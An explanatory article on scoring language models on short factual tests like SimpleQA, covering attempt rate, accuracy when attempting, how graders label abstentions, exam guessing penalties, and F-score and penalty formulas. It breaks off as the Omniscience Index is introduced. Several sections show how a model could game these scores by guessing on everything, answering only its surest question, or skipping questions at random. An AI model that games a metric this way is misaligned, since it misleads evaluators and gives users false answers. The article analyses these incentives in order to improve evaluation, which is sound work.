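# Splitting language model accuracy into attempt rate and accuracy when attempting

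## Three outcomes and two rates

One common way to test a language model is to ask it many short factual questions and compare its replies with an answer key. Graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or, if the model declines to answer, "not attempted".

Developers often report a single number from a test like this: the model's accuracy, meaning the share of all questions that it answered correctly. That number mixes two things, how often the model answers at all and how often it is right when it does. The share of questions to which the model gives an answer, right or wrong, is its attempt rate. The share of those answers that are correct is its accuracy when attempting. Multiply one by the other and the result is the accuracy:

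accuracy = attempt rate × accuracy when attempting

The proof takes one line. If a test has N questions and the model gets R right and W wrong, the attempt rate is (R + W)/N and the accuracy when attempting is R/(R + W). The R + W cancels, which leaves R/N. The same steps give the error rate, the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly:

error rate = attempt rate × (1 − accuracy when attempting)

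Research groups use different names for these measures. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SimpleQA question set, calls accuracy "overall correct" and accuracy when attempting "correct given attempted". In selective prediction, the study of systems that may withhold a prediction, the usual word for the attempt rate is "coverage". If a model answers nothing, its accuracy is zero, but its accuracy when attempting is undefined because there are no attempts to divide by.

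### A test of 100 questions

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 40 right. Model B answers 50, gets 35 of them right and skips the other 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 35 |
| Incorrect | 60 | 15 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 50 |
| Attempt rate | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy when attempting | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 35% |
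| Error rate | 60% | 15% |

A has higher accuracy, 40% to 35%, but B has higher accuracy when attempting, 70% to 40%, and makes only 15 errors to A's 60. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A is better for a pub quiz with no deductions for wrong answers. Someone who wants a fact and can't check it would probably prefer B, since they would at least know to look elsewhere when B doesn't answer.

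B's error rate is easily confused with the chance that an answer from B is wrong. B gave 15 wrong answers to 100 questions, so its error rate is 15%. But it answered only 50 of those questions, so an answer from B has a 30% chance of being wrong.

Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, left 1% of the questions unanswered, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini left 52% unanswered, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Dividing correct answers by attempts gives an accuracy when attempting of about 24% for o4-mini and 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, which is the figure most leaderboards would use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*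 that graders typically count an abstention as incorrect, so B's 50 blanks would be scored the same as A's 60 errors.

### Why a model may leave a question unanswered

The obvious reason for a model to leave a question unanswered is that it has not learned the fact, or has learned it only weakly. It can still produce an answer of the right form. Asked for a stranger's birthday, it can always name a date, which, as OpenAI points out, has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. So an unanswered question usually means that the model could have guessed and did not. When it does not answer because it is uncertain, the reply is an abstention.

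A reply can also be labeled "not attempted" for reasons other than uncertainty. The model may refuse because of a content policy, or it may object that the question is flawed. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, count both admissions of ignorance and replies that point out a problem in the question as abstentions. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, uses one label for admissions of ignorance, refusals and replies too vague to make a factual claim. An attempt rate based on such a label mixes uncertainty with other causes.

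Even when a model abstains only because it is uncertain, whether it answers depends on several of its properties, and it helps to distinguish three of them.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. For example, a perfectly calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024).

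Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. A model can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help in choosing which questions to skip.

Disposition to answer is a model's tendency to attempt a question at a given level of confidence. Two models with the same knowledge and the same confidence in every answer would have very different attempt rates if one answered whenever its confidence reached 20% and the other only when it reached 60%.

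Models seem to vary a great deal in their disposition to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test of abstention in Arctic science, put the same multiple-choice questions to eight current models. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra, two models from the same company. Differences in knowledge could explain some of that spread. But in a second version of the test, where a wrong option replaced the correct one and abstaining was the only good reply, abstention rose by just 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Terra, which never abstained in the first version, must therefore have picked a wrong option in at least 88% of its replies to the second.

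The wording of a conversation can also change the attempt rate, without changing what the model learned in training. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models evidence and varied how an earlier turn stated a claim. Where the evidence was neutral, a confident earlier turn from the assistant lowered abstention by 31.9 points in a Gemma model. An insistent user raised it by 41.3 points in gpt-oss. A third model, Nemotron, almost never abstained, whatever the wording. The rise under insistence should be interpreted with care, because the insistent user asked the model to confirm a claim, and a reply that it could not do so counted as an abstention.

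A model may also abstain because a question resembles those it has learned to decline, largely regardless of its confidence in the particular answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tries to rule out this explanation. It separately measures a question's difficulty, how easily relevant text can be retrieved from outside sources, and features such as topic and question type. Controlling for these let the researchers test whether confidence still predicts abstention among otherwise similar questions.

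### Penalties in human exams

Examiners dealt with guessing long before language models existed. The Army Alpha, the group intelligence test the US Army gave recruits in the First World War, included multiple-choice sections where recruits could score points by luck. *Formulas for Scoring Tests*, an early paper from the University of Oklahoma, put the expected score from chance at 25 points, enough for a grade of C−. The army subtracted wrong answers from right ones on questions with two options and counted only right answers on other questions. Many later intelligence tests copied this practice.

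The general version of this correction is known as formula scoring. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives it as

score = R − W/(C − 1)

where R is the number right, W the number wrong and C the number of options per question. Blanks count for nothing either way. The reasoning is simple: with four options, a person who guesses blindly will get about one question right for every three wrong, so taking off a point for every three wrong answers cancels the expected gain. In Frary's example, an examinee who gets 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. The amount that a wrong answer costs, when a right one earns 1 point and a blank earns 0, is the error penalty. Here it is a quarter of a point.

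Under this system, people who can rule out an option should score higher on average by guessing, but for years examiners told them not to guess if they were unsure. Suppose someone faces 15 four-option questions and knows none of the answers, but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three should yield 5 right and 10 wrong, for a score of 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7 points. A person with the same knowledge who follows the instruction gets zero. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis recommended new instructions that encouraged examinees to answer whenever they could eliminate an option or had a hunch.

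Better instructions did not remove the difficulty entirely. Frary notes that some people leave questions blank because they are timid or wrongly believe that guessing will lower their scores on average. When researchers asked examinees to answer the questions they had skipped, the new answers were right more often than chance would predict. A blank on a human exam is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, and a formula score partly measures willingness to answer when unsure.

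Testing researchers have not settled how much this matters. Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, found that the experiments supported no broad generalisation. The simulations in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* favour a fairly high penalty because the harm to risk-averse students is small compared with the measurement error it prevents. A University of Antwerp teaching guide does not recommend for or against the correction, citing insufficient evidence after 50 years of research.

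Exams are also divided on whether to penalize wrong answers. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014). The College Board (2014), which runs the exam, announced that it would drop the deduction with the redesigned test of spring 2016 and encouraged students to answer every question. Pew Research Center (2026) cautions that scores since then are not directly comparable with earlier ones, partly because of this change. Penalties have lasted longer on other exams. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and the American AMC mathematics contests among the tests that use or have used them.

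### From exams to SimpleQA

Engineers studied the same problem in pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described an optimum rule for when a system should reject an input and make no decision about it, and how errors trade off against rejections.

Some later tests of reading and question answering included questions for which abstaining was the right response. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added over 50,000 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, a test in which a system finds answers in a paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote these to look answerable. A strong system's score, which measured overlap with the reference answers, was 86% on the old version and 66% on the new one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a set of 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions.

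SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, contains 4,326 short questions. Wei and colleagues intended each to have a single, indisputable answer, and they count a reply that gives no answer as neither right nor wrong. On SelfAware, abstaining can be correct because some questions are unanswerable, but a model that abstains on a sound SimpleQA question either lacks the answer or has it and doesn't give it.

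SimpleQA also differs from the exams in that its questions are open-ended, so there is no number of options to put into the exam formula. The Oklahoma paper had already described this problem with human examinees. Someone asked for the capital of Pennsylvania may have narrowed it down to two names or to ten, and their answer doesn't show which. Without a known chance of guessing right, whoever scores the test has to choose an error penalty on other grounds, such as how much harm a wrong answer does.

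### Knowledge and disposition

Attempt rate and accuracy when attempting may not separately measure a model's willingness to answer and its knowledge, as the invented models show. Suppose model A withheld 50 of its 100 answers, 5 right and 45 wrong. That would leave 35 right, 15 wrong and 50 blank, which is exactly model B's record. A and B could be the same model, with the same knowledge but a different willingness to answer, provided that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough for it to withhold mostly wrong ones.

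B could know much more than A, or somewhat less. If B had answered all 100 questions, it would have scored between 35, with every extra answer wrong, and 85, with every extra answer right. It would have needed only 5 correct answers on the 50 questions it left blank to match A.

Each rate depends on both the model's knowledge and its disposition to attempt questions. A model that learns more facts will tend to attempt more questions even if its disposition stays the same. If the model becomes more cautious, its accuracy when attempting will tend to rise even if it learns nothing, as long as it drops its weaker guesses first. It is an open question whether the two rates alone can separate knowledge from disposition and, if not, what else a tester would have to measure.

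## How a reply comes to be graded as not attempted

Measuring an attempt rate requires deciding which replies count as attempts. A model taking SimpleQA replies to each question in free text, with anything from a single name to several paragraphs. A second language model, the grader, then receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and labels the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. As Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, "not attempted" on SimpleQA is therefore the grader's interpretation of the reply, not an action that the model selects.

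### The three labels

Wei and colleagues define each label by comparing the reply with the reference answer. Their example question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Label | Rule | Sample replies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it | Weghorst's name, alone or with the minutes of his goals |
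| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even in a hedged statement | "Virgil van Dijk"; both players' names; Weghorst's name plus an unsure "I think van Dijk" |
| Not attempted | Does not give the full reference answer and does not contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question"; advice to search the internet |

A reply that names Weghorst, the right answer, and then adds van Dijk with some doubt is graded incorrect because it also names a wrong player. Expressing doubt about a right answer does not make a reply incorrect. The grading prompt that Wei and colleagues published includes a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, and a reply that gives both names but adds that the model would have to double-check is graded correct.

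The grader is meant to go by what a reply asserts and ignore how confident it sounds. The label can therefore depend on facts that nobody asked for. Suppose a model declines to name Obama's children but mentions how many he has. Under the grading prompt, the reply counts as not attempted if it gives the right number, two, but as incorrect if it gives three. If a model habitually adds a detail when it declines, getting those details wrong will raise its attempt rate, even though it declines just as often.

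Partial or approximate answers can also be graded as not attempted if they are hedged. When a question asks for the names of two children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but naming Malia and admitting uncertainty about the other child is not attempted. If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect and "around 100k" is not attempted. Both citation estimates reflect about the same knowledge, but only "100k" raises the attempt rate.

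### How OpenAI built the questions

The attempt rate also depends on which questions are in the test. OpenAI had human annotators write questions whose answers would not change over time and that someone could have answered by the end of 2023. For each question, the writer supplied an answer and a link to a page supporting it. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites. This left 4,326 questions in the test.

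To check the test, a third annotator answered 1,000 of its questions, chosen at random. The grader marked 56 of the answers as incorrect, and Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56 by hand. The grader had misgraded 15, and on another 13 the annotator had given an incomplete answer or contradicted their own source. The remaining 28 revealed real problems, such as a question about the distance between two cities that did not specify driving or flying. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the test is faulty, which assumes that the grader never marked a wrong answer as correct. A faulty reference answer hurts only a model that attempts the question, so it slightly lowers accuracy when attempting and does not affect abstentions.

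A different rule may have had a larger effect. While writing a question, the annotator looked at replies to it from four OpenAI models and marked each one as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the annotator had to write a new question. For most of the collection, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier and get some information about how smaller models perform.

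The rule lowers the accuracy of GPT-4 and models like it, but it also raises their attempt rate. The annotators needed a wrong answer, so they could not use a question that GPT-4 always declined, however hard it was. Suppose annotators draft 100 questions, and GPT-4 always gets 40 right, always declines 40 and always gets 20 wrong. Its attempt rate on the drafts is 60% and its accuracy when attempting is 67%. But the test includes only the 20 questions that it gets wrong, so its attempt rate there is 100% and its accuracy is zero. A model whose behaviour was unrelated to GPT-4's would have roughly its usual rates on those 20 questions.

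The real effect must be much weaker than this, because a model's replies vary from run to run and one wrong reply out of four was enough to keep a question. Wei and colleagues checked whether the test was hard only for OpenAI's models and found that Anthropic's Claude models also scored fairly low. That is decent evidence that the questions are hard in general, but it doesn't show whether the rule inflated the attempt rates of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unanswered and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35%, and the way OpenAI chose its questions could have widened that gap.

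### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the test down to 1,000 questions and revised the instructions to the grader. The authors, who work at Google, removed questions in stages:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 | 2,664 |
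| Source's publisher restricts use by AI developers | 809 | 1,855 |
| Over-represented type of answer or topic | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous, or sources conflict | 145 | 1,073 |
| Three leading models all answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

The original test repeated one kind of question often enough to affect a model's attempt rate. It had 119 questions, or 2.7% of the total, about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that declined them all would have had an attempt rate 2.7 percentage points lower because of one obscure topic.

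The 145 questions with ambiguities or conflicting sources are about 12% of the 1,218 that remained at that stage, four times OpenAI's estimate for the original test. This share probably overstates how bad the original was, because in several earlier stages, when Haas and colleagues chose which questions to keep, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Those questions are also the most likely to have a wrong reference answer, since a wrong reference answer can cause correct replies from all three models to be marked incorrect.

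The new test therefore still selects questions that are hard for particular models, now from three companies. Haas and colleagues did this to keep the test difficult after the cleaning had made it easier, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the average score. Later tests have kept the practice. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is a suite of factuality tests, and its test of recall without web search kept only questions that remained challenging for models.

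The changes to grading affect the attempt rate more directly. To find the original grader's weak spots, Haas and colleagues had it label each reply ten times at a setting that makes its output highly random, and then they read the replies whose labels varied most. For some of these, the grader was inconsistent about whether the model had attempted an answer. One model replied that it could not find a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán and suggested that his name might be slightly different. Another replied that the television series *Severance* doesn't state exactly how long a character worked in his department. Haas and colleagues added examples to the prompt so that the grader would consistently label evasive replies as not attempted. That label seems debatable for the *Severance* reply, since the reference answer is seven years and the model said the show doesn't give an exact figure.

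The new prompt also changes how replies that list several possible answers are graded. Under OpenAI's prompt, a reply that offers three possible pairs of names for Obama's children, one of them right, is incorrect. Under the new prompt, it is not attempted unless the model settles on one pair. The change was meant to stop models from gaining by listing guesses. But if the old grader would have marked such replies incorrect, the change lowers the attempt rate and raises accuracy when attempting, even though the replies are the same.

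The revised treatment of numbers mostly affects accuracy. The original prompt required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, while the new one gives an acceptable range for each question. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. A reply of 8,333 was incorrect under the original prompt but is correct under the new one, because the range is 8,199 to 8,365.

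### How much the grader matters

The attempt rate can be very stable when the grader and prompt stay the same. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the UK AI Security Institute's implementation of both tests, reports a rerun in which GPT-5 Nano attempted 42.2% of the questions, the same figure Haas and colleagues published. But the software lets users choose the grader, so two people could run the same code on the same model and get labels from different graders. If users don't name a grader, the model under test grades its own replies.

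*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, compares how three graders label about 3,300 replies, mainly from small open models. Two are language models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, given a version of SimpleQA's grading prompt. The third is a simple program that counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure" or "I don't know". The two language models agreed on whether a reply was an abstention in 97.5% of cases, and the program agreed with Qwen3-30B in 93.8%.

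The language models also seem to label replies more accurately than the program. Moon labelled 300 replies by hand, with a Claude model as a second rater, and settled the disagreements afterwards. On a random sample of 240 of those replies, Qwen's labels matched the final labels 97.1% of the time, and the program's matched 83.8% of the time. The sample is small and one person made the final decisions, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

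Despite 94% agreement with Qwen, the program can miss nearly all of a model's abstentions if that model rarely abstains. Nine of the study's twelve main models almost never declared an abstention in the first sentence unless the prompt told them how to abstain. They discussed the question without answering it. Qwen labelled these replies as not attempted, but the program coded almost none of them as abstentions. For an additional model, RL-Zero General, Qwen counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%, so its attempt rate was 80% by Qwen's labels and 99% by the program's. Moon did not determine which was closer to the truth.

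Differences like this can change a score. Moon computed two scores for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on the same 1,000 replies. Both gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a wrong answer. The score based on Qwen's labels was −0.234 per question, and the score that used the program to identify abstentions was −0.543. The two also differed in which version of the model's answer they checked, but the difference in how they identified abstentions alone accounted for 0.273 of the 0.309 gap. Most of this came from 143 replies that Qwen labeled as abstentions and the program counted as answers. When Moon had the model guess on those questions, it was right only 18% of the time, so counting the replies as answers lowered the score considerably.

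A few points of disagreement between graders matter more when the model rarely abstains. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on the research organisation's own runs of the test, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Swapping one careful grader for another is unlikely to change the conclusion that Claude declines most questions. Gemini's 2%, however, is smaller than the 2.5% of replies on which Moon's two language models disagreed. The comparison is rough because Moon's replies came from much weaker models, but I wouldn't read anything into the difference between an attempt rate of 98% and one of 99%.

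### What the label mixes together

Even a perfect grader would leave a problem, because "not attempted" covers replies that have little in common. Ravikumar distinguishes four things that researchers call abstention:

- A theoretical "I don't know" function. Bastounis and colleagues proved in 2024 that a system that always answers, and reasons consistently across different phrasings of a problem, must give false answers infinitely often on some classes of problem. Avoiding this requires the system to compute, at least implicitly, when to give up. No test measures this function directly.
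- Epistemic abstention, in which the model declines because its confidence is below some threshold.
- Prescriptive or safety refusal, in which a policy rules out the answer that the model would otherwise give.
- A partial or contextual answer, in which the model doesn't know enough to commit itself but has something useful to offer.

People interpreting an attempt rate usually have only epistemic abstention in mind. Such an abstention is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, since a model that declines might still have guessed right. A refusal is no evidence of whether the model knows the answer. Ravikumar would leave refusals to safety tests, because counting them in a capability test would confound capability with safety. Refusals should be rare on SimpleQA, which consists mostly of harmless trivia, but one of its questions asks for the name of the woman a British linguist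 married in 1985, and a model with strict privacy rules might decline to give it.

The "not attempted" label doesn't distinguish a partial answer from no answer, even though a partial answer is evidence of knowledge. A response that names one of Obama's daughters gets the same label as a response that names neither, if both include a statement that the model can't complete the answer. The same applies to a response that narrows the answer down to two candidates.

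Requests for context are harder to interpret. Asking which Obama the user means is better than guessing if the question is ambiguous, and the request may reflect a fault in the question. But when the question is clear, the request may be a way to avoid a question the model can't answer. If the model replies that it can't answer without searching the web, the cause could be ignorance or a habit acquired in training, and the grader can't distinguish the two.

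Some replies hit a length limit before they reach an answer. Developers set this limit in tokens, which are words or word fragments. Inspect Evals at one point allowed 2,048 tokens by default, whereas its later rerun of GPT-5 Nano allowed 128,000. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering, can use up a low limit before it gets to the answer. In Moon's test of one such model, OLMo 3 Think, 35% of replies counted as abstentions under one scoring rule, but nearly half of these (17% of all replies) were unfinished replies rather than decisions to abstain.

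An early training version of another model, SmolLM3, rarely kept to the expected format, and 99% of its replies hit a limit of 256 tokens. The grader labelled most of these as not attempted. Of the replies that it did count as answers, 90% were right, against 46% for the next version. The early version mostly failed to finish its replies, and Moon attributes its good score to this truncation. Judged by the scores alone, it could be mistaken for a cautious model that answers only when it is almost certain.

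A tester could report unfinished replies, refusals and partial answers separately. Ravikumar suggests going further by making abstention a distinct action the model has to select. Moon's results suggest this would make grading much easier. When the prompt told models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", Qwen and the simple program disagreed on 0.4% of replies, down from about 9%. But the same instruction raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, so it can't be used to measure how often those models would have abstained without it.

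## The scores built from the two rates, and when each makes guessing pay

After a grader labels every reply, a tester combines the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions into a score. Every such score implies a confidence threshold. Answering scores better on average than abstaining when the model's probability of being right is above that threshold. The lower the threshold, the more often a model gains by guessing instead of abstaining.

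The thresholds below assume good calibration. An overconfident model would guess too often under any of these scores.

### Accuracy and accuracy when attempting

Accuracy has a threshold of zero. A wrong answer and an abstention both leave the number of correct answers unchanged, so any guess with some chance of being right raises expected accuracy. A model can therefore game accuracy by answering everything. Suppose model B, which got 35 questions right and 15 wrong and left 50 blank, filled in its blanks and got 2 of them right. Its accuracy would rise from 35% to 37%, and its wrong answers would increase from 15 to 63.

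Accuracy when attempting has the opposite problem. Say a model has R right answers and W wrong ones, and it attempts one more question with probability p of being right. Its expected accuracy when attempting becomes

(R + p)/(R + W + 1)

which is higher than R/(R + W) only if p is higher than R/(R + W). An extra answer therefore helps only if it is more likely to be right than the model's average answer. Model B is right on 70% of its attempts, so answering a question with 65% confidence would lower its score.

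Dropping its least certain answers would raise B's average. The next least certain answers would then pull down the new average, so dropping them would raise it again, until B answered only the question it was surest of. A model that attempted just one of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and got it right would score 100%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* notes that guessing is the best strategy for accuracy, while accuracy when attempting "incentivizes hedging".

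### The F-score

A tester can report both rates, but a leaderboard needs one number to rank models by. Wei and colleagues suggested the F-score, adapted from a measure common in information retrieval. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempting, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of the two, so a model must do well on both to get a high F-score.

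With N questions in the test, the reciprocals are N/R and (R + W)/R. They add up to (N + R + W)/R, so

F = 2R/(N + R + W) = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

If a model answers every question, its F-score equals its accuracy. Model A, with 40 right out of 100 and no blanks, therefore has an F-score of 40%. Model B has an F-score of 2 × 35/(100 + 50), or 46.7%. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026), a paper on reducing false answers, reports an F-score with the same formula to detect models that have become so cautious that they stop providing facts.

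To find the threshold, write D for the denominator, N + R + W. One more attempt adds 1 to D whether the answer is right or wrong, and it adds 2p to the numerator on average. The attempt raises the expected F-score if

(2R + 2p)/(D + 1) > 2R/D

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves p > R/D. Since F is 2R/D, this means

p > F/2

A guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. For model B the threshold is about 23%. If B attempted ten more questions with a 30% chance on each, it would get 3 more right on average, and its F-score would rise to 76/160, or 47.5%. With a 20% chance on each, it would get 2 more right on average, and its F-score would fall to 74/160, or 46.3%.

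GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% on SimpleQA in 2024. The threshold for guessing is half of that, 19.2%, so giving an answer with only a 20% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

Wei and colleagues describe the problem more mildly. They warn that a model gains by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure, a limitation that Adam Kalai pointed out to them. This is true because F can't exceed 100%, so the threshold, F/2, can't exceed 50%. But the warning could suggest that guesses below 50% don't help, when the threshold was far lower for every model they tested. The highest F-score, o1-preview's 44.8%, gives a threshold of about 22%.

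Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved a similar result for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* shows that a calibrated classifier does best by labelling an item positive when its probability of being positive is at least half the highest F-score the classifier can reach. The same reasoning applies to SimpleQA's score. Its denominator contains the number of questions instead of the number of items that really are positive, but both numbers are constants.

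Lipton and colleagues point out that, under the F-score, the right decision about an item depends on all the other items. This oddity carries over to question answering. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini had an F-score of 8.6%, so it gained from any guess with more than a 4.3% chance of being right. On the recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Gemini 3 Pro had an F-score of 77.0%, so its guesses needed more than a 38.5% chance. The weaker a model is, the less likely a guess has to be right for the model to gain from it. This seems backwards, since a false answer does a user no less harm when the model is also bad at other questions.

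The other concerns a model with no discrimination, whose confidence is the same on every question. If each answer has the same chance q of being right, k attempts give an expected F-score of 2qk/(N + k), which rises with k. So even if such a model is right only 5% of the time, it gets its highest expected F-score by answering every question.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and left 35.0% unanswered, for an F-score of 35.0%. If it had guessed on the unanswered questions and got a fifth of them right, its F-score would have risen by less than a point, to 35.9%, while its error rate would have risen from 36% to 64%. The incentive to guess is small in this case, but the more serious problem is that the F-score hardly changes when the number of false answers nearly doubles.

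### Fixed penalties

The alternative that Wei and colleagues describe is to subtract a set amount for each wrong answer, as human examiners have done. With an error penalty of L points,

score = (correct − L × incorrect)/all questions

An answer with probability p of being right earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. An abstention earns nothing, so answering pays if

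p − L(1 − p) > 0

and solving for p gives the threshold:

t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. To get a threshold of t, a tester should set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

The exam formula from the first section is a special case. It deducts 1/(C − 1) points for a wrong answer on a question with C options, which sets the threshold at 1/C, the chance that a blind guess is right. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point on five-option questions, so its threshold was 20%. A penalty of 3 or 9 raises the threshold to 75% or 90%, which deters a model from answering even when it is probably right.

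The F-score can also be read as a penalty score whose penalty varies by model. Putting t = F/2 into t/(1 − t) gives a penalty of F/(2 − F). For GPT-4o in 2024, the penalty is 0.24 points, about the same as the old SAT deduction. For GPT-4o-mini, it is less than 0.05 points. Only a model that got everything right would have a penalty of 1 point.

With a fixed penalty, the threshold doesn't depend on how the model does on other questions. Wei and colleagues say this removes the loophole in the F-score, though they concede the choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues argue that the right penalty depends on the use, because an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false figure for how many people a lift can carry. They think a penalty of 1 is arguably better than none, but not appropriate everywhere.

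### Paying for abstentions

A tester can create the same incentive without negative points by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. If t is 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they found it simpler to explain.

The two versions always rank models in the same order at a given threshold. Subtracting t from a score with abstention credit and dividing the result by 1 − t gives the score with penalties. A right answer stays at 1, an abstention goes from t to 0, and a wrong answer goes from 0 to −t/(1 − t), which is −L.

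Abstention credit also makes it easy to see how the two rates enter the score. A model earns its accuracy, plus t for each question it leaves blank:

score = attempt rate × accuracy when attempting + t × (1 − attempt rate)

A model that always abstains scores t. Subtracting that from both sides leaves, as Moon states it in slightly different terms,

score − t = attempt rate × (accuracy when attempting − t)

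So a model outscores one that never answers only if its accuracy when attempting is above the threshold. The difference between their scores is the attempt rate times the accuracy when attempting minus the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, model A scores 0.1 lower than the model that never answers, since 1 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.1, and model B scores 0.1 higher, since 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.1. At a threshold of 0.75, both score lower, A by 0.35 and B by 0.025.

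By the same formula, a model can game a penalty score if its accuracy when attempting is below the threshold. It can raise its expected score by answering fewer questions, even if it picks the ones to skip at random. At a penalty of 3, B scores 35 − 3 × 15 = −10 on its 100 questions. If it withheld a random half of its answers, its expected score would be −5, and if it withheld all of them, it would score 0. Either change would make B less useful, and B would be no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. By contrast, skipping questions at random always lowers the expected F-score of a model that gets anything right.

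Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, stating the scoring rule in each prompt. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

Comparing scores across thresholds needs care because the two versions differ in scale, by a ratio that depends on the threshold. A gain of 0.05 points under abstention credit equals 0.1 points under penalties at a threshold of 0.5, but 0.5 points at a threshold of 0.9. Moon reports both scales where the choice of scale affects the interpretation.

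The thresholds can greatly affect the attempt rate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model takes a long test, with its confidence spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If it answers only the questions on which its confidence is above t, its attempt rate is 1 − t and its accuracy when attempting is (1 + t)/2, the midpoint between t and 1. Its F-score is then (1 − t²)/(2 − t), which is highest where it equals 2t, at t = 2 − √3, or about 27%. The table shows what the model should do to maximise each score.

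| Score to maximise | Threshold | Attempt rate | Accuracy when attempting | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| F-score | 27% | 73% | 63% | 46% | 27% |
| Penalty of 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Penalty of 3 | 75% | 25% | 87.5% | 21.9% | 3.1% |
| Penalty of 9 | 90% | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy when attempting | Just below its highest confidence | Near 0% | Near 100% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

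The model knows the same facts in every row, but someone who saw only its accuracy might conclude that it knew five times as much in the first row as in the row for a penalty of 9.

### The Omniscience Index

The Omniscience Index is a penalty score with L = 1. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test behind it, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

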